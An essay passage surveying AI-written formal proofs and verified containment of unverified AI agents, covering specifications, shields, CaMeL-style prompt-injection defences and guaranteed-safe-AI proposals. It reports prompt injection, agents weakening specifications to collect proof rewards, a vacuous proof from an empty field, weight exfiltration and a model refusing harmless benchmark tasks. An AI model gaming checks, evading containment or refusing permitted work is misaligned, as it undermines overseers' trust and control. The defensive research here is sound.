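A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model hallucinates, the proof checker rejects the result and the model tries again. Even if 99 out of 100 attempts are nonsense, the one that passes the checker is as good as a proof by a careful mathematician, and the failures use only computing time.

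Lean's kernel can be small because it treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. In most programming languages, a type such as "whole number" limits which values an expression can have. In Lean, "n + 0 = n for every whole number n" is also a type. An expression of this type is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of the equation for that n, so applying it to 5 gives a proof that 5 + 0 = 5. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, the kernel uses a fixed set of rules to work out the proof's type from the types of its parts, then compares that type with the statement. This check doesn't depend on how the proof was found.

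A stronger prover can therefore help people guarantee more without making the guarantees less reliable. It cannot prove everything, since some true statements have no proof and others probably have no short one. But many useful statements went unproved only because experts' time was too expensive.

An AI prover may still produce a file that Lean accepts but that doesn't prove the intended statement. *AXLE* (2026), which presents online tools for Lean, explains that users can define their own notation, add axioms and write programs that generate proofs. A file can also contain "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. AXLE's verification tool rejects any proof that uses "sorry" or an axiom outside Lean's three standard ones. But it doesn't recheck everything from scratch, so it could miss a file that inserts unchecked results directly into Lean's memory. Slower tools offer stricter checks.

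A stronger prover is also more likely to find and exploit any flaw in the kernel. Checking the same proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months later a reviewer found a serious gap that took Wiles a year to repair. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a multi-year project in 2024 to write a version that the proof checker Lean could verify.

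In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had completed a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Anthropic reports that the work used about six billion output tokens from a general-purpose internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

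The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maps how the theorems depend on each other. So the proof search depended on good organisation as well as a capable model.

Readers can trust the result without reading the 13 million lines. The theorem's statement is one line long, and a separate program confirmed that it matches the statement in Mathlib. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, unlike the invalid proof of the same theorem that Trail of Bits published.

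Claude's proof did not require new mathematics because it followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes verification as the easier part of mathematics and discovery as the harder part. For safety guarantees, however, verification matters more than discovery.

AI systems also produce new mathematics faster than people can easily check it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems, according to The Next Web. Checking a new result by hand can take months or years, and Anthropic expects that write-ups meant for human readers will commonly come with formal proofs. A proof checker's kernel catches a wrong sign in a step of a formal proof, but it accepts a wrong sign in the theorem statement if the altered statement is also provable.

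### The cost of seL4

Before AI could write such proofs, the standard example of verified software was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls how programs share memory and communicate, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. seL4's proof of functional correctness shows that its C code does exactly what its specification describes, for every input. Further proofs connect the C code to the compiled program, and the specification to security properties such as access control.

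The microkernel has about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of C per person per working day. At that rate, verification was worth the effort only for small programs whose failure would be very damaging.

### No crashes in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. They used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs rely on. All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with fuzzers.

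Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications that cover every input of up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try a noticeable fraction of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the specified property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a check that stops the program if something the programmer assumed is false.

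A proof can cover so many inputs because a program handles most of them with the same few instructions. Suppose a function copies n bytes into a buffer with room for 100, one byte at a time, and refuses to start if n is greater than 100. Let i be the number of bytes copied so far. The prover needs an invariant, a condition that holds before every round of the loop. Here it is

0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 100

The condition is true at the start, when i = 0. The loop copies another byte only if i < n, so the byte goes into position i, which is below 100 and so inside the buffer. Afterwards i has grown by one and is still at most n. The function therefore never writes outside the buffer, whatever the bytes are. If the programmer had forgotten to reject values of n above 100, the proof would fail, and calling the function with n = 101 would trigger the bug.

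Real libraries contain many loops, and their invariants can involve complicated arrangements of memory. Experts used to spend much of their time finding these invariants. Claude had to find them for compiled code, which consists of simple machine instructions and lacks the original program's names and structure.

The article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts the work at about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a compiled program with 18,000 instructions (about 33 lines per instruction). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that could make libexpat, a library that reads XML files, write beyond the end of a buffer.

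A library that never crashes could still return the wrong answer every time. In one case, Anthropic and Theorem went further than ruling out crashes and proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its compression format. The no-crash proofs cover only 239 entry points, so a program that calls a library in some other way could still crash it.

The proofs are also limited to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set, and they assume a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. Most servers and laptops use x86 processors, so the compiled program people run on them is not the one the proofs cover. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), Leip describes a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which the security company Zellic believes is the first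 public proof of its kind. x86 is harder to model, but this proof suggests that RISC-V was chosen for convenience and is not a fundamental limit.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose a more ambitious property to prove about a single program, libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. The protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves security properties of libsignal after compilation for the 64-bit Arm processors found in most phones.

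The proofs cover the protocol's handshake, which lets two people agree on a secret key, and its "ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as the conversation continues. Some proofs show that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages (forward secrecy), and that the conversation becomes secure again once both sides have exchanged new keys (post-compromise security). Others concern the secrecy of the handshake and whether each participant is who they claim to be.

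AI models and human experts first translated Signal's security goals into Lean. Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, states that experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People need to read only the roughly 26,000 lines that the proofs take on trust, or about one for every 250 lines of proof. Those lines contain the specifications and a description of what each Arm instruction does.

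The project took four weeks, according to the *Wired* article quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). Even if the technical report's nine authors had all worked on it full time, that would be about eight months of one person's work, compared with 20 years for seL4. The comparison is rough, because the four weeks may not include building AlphaProof Code and the two projects proved different things, but the difference is so large that it would remain even after big corrections.

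The agents found no new flaws in the code they examined. That could mean that the code is good or that the specifications are too weak to detect anything. DeepMind tested the second possibility by running the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. The system identified the vulnerabilities and showed that those versions could not meet the specification. This check is useful, but it only shows that the specifications exclude the kinds of mistake people already knew about.

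The guarantee also depends on cryptographic assumptions. Some of the proofs are symbolic, which means they assume that encryption is unbreakable without the key. Others are computational. They allow the attacker to use any efficient algorithm, and show that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Such a proof would also show that NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly, which is a famous open question.

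More capable AI could undermine such assumptions. The Next Web reports that in July 2026 Claude found flaws that expert review had missed in two cryptographic algorithms. A proof that assumes an algorithm is secure remains valid after someone breaks the algorithm, but it no longer guarantees anything useful.

The proof leaves out much of what protects a message. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the omissions. The proof also excludes side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a secret from, say, how long a computation takes. WhatsApp runs its own software, so the result supports its encryption design but not its code.

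### Longer proofs at a lower price

AI has made proofs cheaper but not shorter. The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for each line of C. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports about 75 lines of Lean per line of C for a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the projects used different proof assistants and SafeJIT's proofs cover machine code for two types of processor.

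The first version of SafeJIT needed 45 lines of proof per line of C. Its developers then added optimisations that make the translated programs faster, such as better use of the processor's registers, and the proof grew fastest for these additions. This is a small example of the tradeoff, since better performance made the proof longer, but the developers still completed it.

Software also changes often, and a proof about one version doesn't cover the next. SafeJIT limits the extra work by splitting the proof into modules, so a change to one function mostly requires rechecking the proof of that function. Existing proofs can also help with new ones. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI coding agents moved CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents had the original proofs to work from, which made this easier than verifying a new compiler.

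For ordinary software, the claim that verification becomes infeasible as systems get larger now looks much weaker. Proofs with millions of lines are no longer prohibitive. The main effort has shifted to the parts that a proof kernel cannot check.

### When the model is not the code

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the right one. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recommends first confirming that the formal statement matches the intended claim, then using the effort saved on checking steps to judge the result. Confirming the match takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it may be the hardest part of verifying a large program.

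In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus of the company Runtime Verification divide the problem into two questions: whether the mathematical model describes the real program, and whether the specification expresses what people want.

Tolmach and Klaus begin with a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a toolkit for building AI agents into formal languages and look for problems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them does not show that the remaining code is correct. The translation is only Claude's interpretation of the code, so if it left out an error path, a proof about the translation would not cover that path. A wrong translation does less harm when the goal is to find bugs, because a programmer can confirm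 each bug in the real code.

Such mistakes are common. The SysMoBench benchmark tests how well AI models can describe real distributed systems in TLA+, a language for specifying programs that run at the same time. Tolmach and Klaus report that frontier models' descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, it wrote something close to the appendix of a well-known paper on the general method. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

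Another AI-written description, of the coordination software ZooKeeper, contained a subtler error. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by voting, and a server can change its vote. The real code stores the votes in a table with one entry per server, so a new vote overwrites the old one. The description stored them in a set, which kept both, so any proof based on it applies to an election in which outdated votes still count.

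Verifying compiled code avoids most of this problem. Nobody has to translate the program, because the proof is about the exact bytes the processor will run. The proof still requires a model of the processor, and often of the operating system, but people write that model once and can use it for every program. They are also more likely to find errors in the model when many projects use it.

For programs where a proof about the source code is preferable, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into a model by fixed rules that someone has proved correct. It takes less work to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. This check has the usual limits of testing, but the guarantee relies on testing only for the translation.

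### True theorems that mean nothing

Specifications can be reused this way only if the property is very general. "The program does not crash" means much the same for every library, which helped Anthropic and Theorem cover so many. Forward secrecy had to be spelled out for Signal's particular keys and messages, and experts had to read the specification.

AI models can draft such specifications, but they sometimes change the meaning. FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, tests whether AI systems faithfully translate mathematical statements, including false ones, into Lean. One false statement was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI translator called Kimina restricted x to whole numbers in its translation. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem.

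Lean would correctly accept a proof of this theorem. Cornish and colleagues found such silent corrections in all the specially trained translators they tested. The problem was worst in the translators that were best at translating true statements, so skill at formalising doesn't ensure faithfulness. This result may not carry over to general-purpose frontier models, but other studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite found similar problems. In one, 89.5% of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. In another, AI-written program specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

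Training can make this worse. If an agent is rewarded whenever a proof succeeds, it may find weakening the specification easier than proving the original or reporting a bug. The usual defence, which DeepMind used, is to separate writing specifications from proving them, so that the prover cannot change a specification once people have approved it. This works as long as those people notice any errors in the specification.

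In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles doubts that people can check claims of formal verification as fast as AI produces them. Anyone can confirm a bug report by running the program, but a claim that a program has no bugs of some kind is much harder to assess, because a mistake in any definition may invalidate it. People used to trust verified systems such as seL4 and CompCert partly because other experts had studied them for years, and even those systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is too much for experts to study as closely. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "verified" and instead list the properties they proved and their assumptions.

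This is a sensible reform, and both the Anthropic and DeepMind announcements already state their limits. It would also help buyers see when a proof covers little of what they care about. But it doesn't make the proofs less useful, because someone who carefully reads 26,000 lines and accepts them has learned something about Signal that no feasible number of tests could show.

Keles also argues that some software has no precise notion of correctness. Engineers can define what a database should do, but not what makes a user interface pleasant. A stronger prover doesn't help with the interface because there is no definition to prove it against.

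### Proofs by AI are not proofs about AI

None of these proofs is about the behaviour of the AI model that wrote it. Claude could have been careless or even deceptive while working on libexpat, and a valid proof would still show that the specified entry points do not crash. This independence makes the method attractive, but it also means that thousands of correct proofs do not guarantee how the same model will answer a request for medical advice.

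Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote the October study and worked on the library proofs, also led the earlier work on compact proofs about small transformers. In that work, the best of the shorter proofs established an accuracy of only about 95%. In 2026, with Claude as the prover, they and their colleagues proved that compiled programs with thousands of instructions never crash on any input of up to 64 MB. The tools had improved a great deal in the meantime, so this is not a fair measure of the difference in difficulty. But the programs had an advantage over the transformers because programmers had written them for reasons that a prover could recover, as with the check that keeps n below 100.

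Stronger AI provers may eventually find such reasons inside trained networks. They could discover structure that people have missed, or find a less wasteful way to combine the small errors that weakened the compact proofs. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model, and a better prover will not find a short proof of a network's good behaviour if none exists.

A prover also needs a statement to prove. People can review a draft specification of forward secrecy because cryptographers know what it should contain. If an AI system wrote a specification of a harmless assistant, nobody would know how to check it. The software around a model is easier to specify, and since it is ordinary code, the methods that worked for Signal can apply to it directly.

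## Can an unverified model work inside a verified system?

A system can have a guarantee even if nobody has verified the model inside it, provided that ordinary software controls everything the model can affect. The model proposes an action, and a checker tests the proposal against a specification before the software acts. The software carries out the proposal if it passes and otherwise does something safe, which may mean doing nothing. Only this software needs a proof, so the model can be any size, and its makers don't have to sacrifice accuracy to make it verifiable. The main drawback is that the checker also blocks some useful work.

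### An agent that may write only to approved folders

Suppose an agent may change files only in folders that its user has approved. The model can propose one kind of action, write(path, contents). The checker works out which file the path refers to and whether that file is in an approved folder. If it is, the software writes the file. Otherwise, the software leaves the disk unchanged and reports the refusal to the model.

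The guarantee is that every file the agent has changed is in an approved folder. This is true at the start, when the agent has changed nothing. Each step either changes a file in an approved folder or changes nothing, so the guarantee holds after any number of steps. The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its proposals, so it also covers a model that is mistaken or deceptive.

The method works under three conditions:

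1. The checker can decide whether an action is allowed from the action itself and facts it already knows.
2. Every relevant action goes through the checker.
3. A safe fallback is always available.

These requirements are harder to meet for more useful agents. If the agent can also run programs, no checker can always predict which files a program will change (Rice's theorem), so the software must check each write as the program attempts it. Blocking a write is usually harmless, but an autopilot can't respond to a bad proposal by doing nothing.

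The guarantee also doesn't rule out all damage to files. An agent could replace a good report with nonsense and still comply with the specification, as long as the report is in an approved folder.

### Shields and their effect on reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues added runtime checks called shields to such programs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018).

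A shield has to look further ahead than the next step. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but no action can save it. The designer therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the surroundings. If there are finitely many possible situations, a computer can find the ones from which safety can be maintained:

1. Start with all situations that don't already break the specification.
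2. Remove each situation in which every available action might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

In every remaining situation, at least one action is certain to lead to another remaining situation. The shield allows only such actions, so a system that starts in one of these situations always stays within them. The proof relies on the world model as part of its trusted base, so if the model assumes dry roads, the proof doesn't apply on icy ones.

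A shield cannot raise the highest possible reward, because it only removes options. But it can help a program learn faster by preventing disasters during training. Nils Jansen and colleagues found in 2020 that a shield cut the number of training games a Pac-Man program needed by orders of magnitude. Their shield blocked high-risk moves, which made safety likely but not guaranteed.

Whether a shield lowers performance after training depends on the reward. Suppose a delivery robot can take a 10-minute route with a 1 in 1,000 risk of collision or a 14-minute route with no risk. If the reward treats a collision as 1,000 lost minutes, the short route averages 11 minutes, counting the risk of collision, so a shield that forbids any such risk adds three minutes per trip. If a collision counts as 10,000 lost minutes, the short route averages 20, so a well-trained robot would take the long route anyway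 and the shield doesn't lower its performance.

### Proofs about agent software

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied the same idea to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building language model agents. They used Claude models to write the specifications and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. The proofs treat the AI model as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted types, so the software has to behave correctly whichever of these actions the model returns.

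The verified interface has only four types of action. The proofs show that the agent reads files only inside a chosen workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stays within a set number of steps. A simple state machine expresses the policy, and a more detailed one describes how PocketFlow handles actions. To prove that the policy holds, Dafny checks that each step of the detailed machine matches a permitted step of the simple one. The check took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each route through the software.

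Moon and Varshney state that the method covers only properties expressible in terms of the actions, their arguments and the recorded state, which excludes truthfulness and manipulation. They also assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. Dafny translates the verified code into Python, but the proof covers only the detailed state machine, not the running Python program or the hardware. Moon and Varshney therefore also recommend isolating the whole agent with conventional security tools.

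They also found a proof that established less than it appeared to. The standard specification had no field for some important actions of a second agent, which retrieved documents. When the AI that wrote the proofs could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field empty. A rule about an empty record is always true, so the proof succeeded and passed all three of their tests for weak specifications.

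Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable model does not weaken the guarantee. This is true of the theorem if the interface is fixed, because the theorem already covers every action the model could choose. But a capable model is more useful with more tools, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that an interface with a general command line is only as safe as the command line. The assumptions about unverified software also matter more if the model is good at finding flaws. The conflict is between the guarantee and the range of actions people want the agent to take.

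### Keeping instructions apart from data

Agents that read emails and web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a system that defends against this with software around the model.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. A planning model receives the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. An interpreter runs the program, using a second model, which has no tools, to read the notes and return a summary. The notes can affect the wording of the summary or which planned branch the program takes, but they can't add a step. This property is called control-flow integrity.

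Control-flow integrity doesn't stop untrusted text from influencing the data that the program passes to a tool, so CaMeL also labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, it can block an email if the recipient isn't allowed to read its contents.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark covering office work, banking and travel, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to other agents'. Later measurements found larger performance losses.

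*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which one agent delegates work to others. Running CaMeL on each agent separately does not guarantee control-flow integrity for the team, because one agent's output can become another agent's instructions. The paper's version of CaMeL restores the guarantee by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The table shows the share of tasks that teams completed with and without this version. AssetOpsBench consists of industrial maintenance tasks, and MultiAgentDojo adapts AgentDojo for teams.

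| Model | AssetOpsBench, without | AssetOpsBench, with | MultiAgentDojo, without | MultiAgentDojo, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, the guarantee lowered the scores of the two strongest models by an average of 14 percentage points and those of the other three by 32 points. The results suggest that better models lose less performance under this guarantee, though the pattern isn't perfectly regular, and with only about 100 tasks per benchmark, each figure could be off by up to about ten points. Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores were also lower because it refused some harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, the guarantee reduced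 its success rate from 91% to 84%.

Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data are. A better planner can handle many other tasks by preparing a branch for each likely case. But "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" could require almost anything. The user wants the entries in the app to decide what the agent does, which the guarantee forbids.

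### The price of controlling data

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's data policies, so their figures cover only control-flow integrity. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the effect of the policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. There were only 16 different tasks, so these figures are imprecise, but the drop is large.

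Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, untrusted text has to determine who gets the money. A policy that forbids this blocks the task, while an exception leaves the payment outside the guarantee. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can declare such exceptions before it sees the data. It completed 75% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 65% with MiMo. Without exceptions, the MiMo figure fell to 54%. These results are not fully comparable with CaMeL's because the agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

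Their system has a stronger mathematical basis than CaMeL, which has no comparable proof that its data tracking is sound. They proved in Lean that secret data cannot affect public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in their language, including those a model writes while the agent runs. It also covers the interpreter that calls the model.

Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property for their own system, FIDES. It stops an agent from sending secret data directly but doesn't prevent an observer from inferring something about that data from the agent's choice of tools. Preventing such inferences would rule out almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. With its policies switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent, so the machinery itself reduces task completion only slightly.

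Performance drops more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a planner write the whole program before the task began. They tested this design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction. The restricted agent solved 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% within five. The design guarantees control flow but not data flow. A click at certain coordinates might open a menu or delete a file, so a policy can't separate safe clicks from harmful ones without information about what is on the screen.

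### Checking the whole plan

A check on individual actions can block an action but cannot ensure that the agent takes one. For example, a security team may require an agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing its work. An agent that stops while an incident is still open breaks this rule without taking any forbidden action.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules by checking CaMeL's program before it runs. The software translates the program into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and can revise the program. The software treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. CaMeL's ordinary checks are still needed for facts known only once the program is running, such as who may read a particular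 document.

### What specialists would verify

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. The specialists ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among security priorities and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the report's authors work for companies that sell related services.

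Gekker and colleagues propose verifying the infrastructure around models, such as access controls and the isolation of sensitive processes. They think verification could secure substantial parts of this infrastructure but not eliminate all risks. They expect AI-written code and proofs to make verification affordable for many more components.

One proposal is a network with a proven limit on how much data an agent can send out. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters is about a terabyte, so with a limit of one gigabyte a day, sending out a complete copy would take nearly three years. The network can enforce this limit by counting bytes, without interpreting the data. But the limit would not stop a harmful message of a few hundred bytes.

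### Harms that depend on meaning

The first condition fails for persuasion and bad advice, because a checker can't tell from the message and the facts it has whether the message is harmful. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another. A checker can confirm the message's recipient and length, but judging the advice requires medical facts about that patient. Manipulation can be even harder to detect, because every message may be true and the harm may come from what the model leaves out over many conversations.

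Developers can use a second language model to judge each message. This may prevent a lot of harm, but the system's safety then depends on another unverified model. Gekker and colleagues warn against relying on AI agents to review each other's actions, since agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. Testing the judge can support an upper bound on its error rate, subject to the usual assumptions about future inputs.

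A developer could restore a strict guarantee by limiting what the model can output. For example, a pharmacy's assistant might answer only by choosing one of 500 leaflets that a pharmacist has approved. A simple checker could then guarantee that patients receive only approved leaflets, but not that each patient receives the right one.

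## What do proposals for guaranteed-safe AI promise, and do the objections defeat them?

An approved leaflet's effect on patients depends on facts outside the software, so a guarantee about outcomes needs a world model that covers those facts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general plan for AI safety around such models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme with the same aim. Critics reply that nobody can model the parts of the world that matter most, especially people.

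### A bound that depends on a model

The plan has three components: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects on the world, and a verifier. Let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. For each situation and action, the world model m gives a set of possible probability distributions over what happens next. The verifier tries to prove that

Pr(harm | π, m) ≤ δ

for every possibility that m allows, where δ is the highest risk that society will accept.

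The model m can give a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. A model of a road, for example, might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to ten metres per second. The proof must then cover every such movement. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people and other systems too complex to predict.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it. The table gives some of the levels.

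| Component | Scale | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | A learned black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3); a model proved consistent with the laws of physics (4); a proof for all possible worlds, which needs no model (5) |
| Specification | 0–7 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets (2); handwritten rules for limited properties (3) | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety (6); everything people want in every context (7) |
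| Verifier | 0–10 | Standard tests (2); automated searches for failures (4) | A proven limit on the probability of failure (9); the same, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which excludes ordinary testing, but they don't always need an elaborate world model. For example, the guarantee that an agent changes files only in approved folders holds whatever happens outside the computer, so it is close to level 5 for world models.

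When a proof does rely on a world model, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how far it applies to the real world. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this is about 92% for a day. Reaching 97% for a year would require an ε of about one in a billion. A proof can't supply ε, so engineers have to estimate it from observation. By the rule of three, showing that ε is below one in a billion takes about three billion steps without an error, or 95 years at one step per second. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a backup system ready.

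### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed a more ambitious programme, in which proofs would control hardware as well as software. Chips would run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof that they meet their specifications. Drones, factories and DNA synthesis machines would check a proof before they acted. Secure hardware would also enforce rules for changing these checks.

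Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety proofs could stop a bioterrorist at several stages, since the AI that designs a virus, the chips that run the AI and the machine that makes the DNA would all require them. They call such proofs the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible.

They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. The deployed programs would be this code rather than neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. Their prediction that AI would soon write such proofs has largely come true. But nobody has turned a large language model into verifiable ordinary code, so for now the only way to use its abilities is to run the network itself.

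A proof that an act is impossible also applies only to a formal description of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In one known technique, the attacker reads a row of memory so often that bits in the neighbouring row flip.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. That is a good answer to Goertzel, but the memory attack needed no new physics and worked because the formal description left out something that hardware engineers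 could have known.

### A committee of theories

Any single world model may be wrong, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose considering many. Each candidate model, or theory, has a plausibility that depends on how likely it seemed at first and how well it predicted the data. To judge a proposed action, we multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm that it predicts. We then take the theory with the highest product and use its prediction as the limit on the risk. Here is an example with three theories:

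| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| C | 1% | 30% | 0.0030 |

Theory B has the highest product, so the limit is 5%. This is more cautious than the plausibility-weighted average prediction of 0.84%.

The proof assumes that the true theory is also the most plausible one. Theory B's product is at least as high as the true theory's, and B is no more plausible, so B must predict at least as much harm. The true risk is therefore at most 5%. If the true theory is C, this reasoning fails, and the real risk is 30%.

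Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible and stays so, if it was on the list from the start and the data are independent observations from a fixed source. But nobody can be sure whether that point has arrived. An agent's actions also change what it observes, so its data are usually not independent. For such data, the paper gives limits that hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally loosens them.

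Developers would not have to write a specification of harm, but they would need data that contain information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work. They also warn that an agent might seek out situations where harm occurs but does not appear in the records. Calculating the plausibilities exactly is usually infeasible, so a practical system would have to approximate them.

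### Keeping a power grid at 50 hertz

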